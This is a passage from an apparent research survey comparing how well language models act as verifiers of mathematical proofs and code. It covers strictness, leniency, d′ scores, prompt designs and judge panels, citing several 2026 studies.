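| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.49 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separated valid from invalid proofs about equally well, but Opus was more lenient and caught about half as many invalid ones. GPT-5.2 separated them less well, since it rejected many valid proofs without catching more invalid ones than GPT-5.5.

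The stricter model, GPT-5.5, rejected 35 percentage points more of the invalid proofs than Opus did, but its lead shrank to 20 points when a rejection also had to give reasons that agreed with the experts'.

For the verifier that Kong and colleagues trained, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.75 before training and 0.85 after training with a reward for the verdict alone, so that reward mainly made the verifier stricter. d′ was about 1.63 after training that also covered the verifier's reasons and used more annotated proofs as well as repaired ones. These figures are rough because the test set had only 94 proofs, but the last increase is too large to be explained by a change in strictness.

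In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had the same six models judge expert-graded olympiad proofs under different prompts. A strict prompt asking for step-by-step evaluation brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models, but also led them to reject many correct ones. GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over correct and flawed proofs, fell by about 27 points.

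The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than the frontier models, but the rates at which they rejected correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues found that verifiers wrongly accepted proofs either by repeating the faulty reasoning and approving it, or by supplying a missing argument themselves and giving the proof credit for it. One of their new prompts makes use of this tendency to fill gaps by telling the verifier to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

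With 12 such prompts, gpt-oss-120b found nearly all of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, though individual prompts led it to reject up to 37.3% of correct ones. The researchers therefore built a panel of 12 judgements, using a general prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepted a proof if at least eight judgements were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the average accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 75.5% to 85.2%. Across the models, the panel accepted fewer flawed proofs and also rejected fewer correct ones, so it did more than make the models stricter or more lenient. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), by contrast, different ways of combining cheap judges mostly reduced one of these errors while increasing the other. Requiring unanimity raised precision, and a majority vote raised recall.

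A critic can also be lenient because it grades the faults it reports as minor. In the audit of general code, a stronger model from the same company as the program's author blocked only about 4% of the defective programs in eight readings. When the analysis counted every fault the model mentioned, including those it had marked as advisory, it had flagged 59.1% of the defective programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for the reviewer from another company. Some of the stronger model's objections may have been unrelated to the actual bug, and its different sampling settings may also have affected the comparison.

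Prompted critics can miss errors embedded in research-level proofs and raise pedantic objections to valid ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used ten invalid and eleven valid proofs, GPT-5.4 did both when it judged each proof as a whole. An agent that checked the proofs step by step found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the valid ones. It rejected one of the other three because the proof divided by numbers that the stated definition allows to be zero. Experts in the field assume these numbers are nonzero, but the proof didn't state that assumption.
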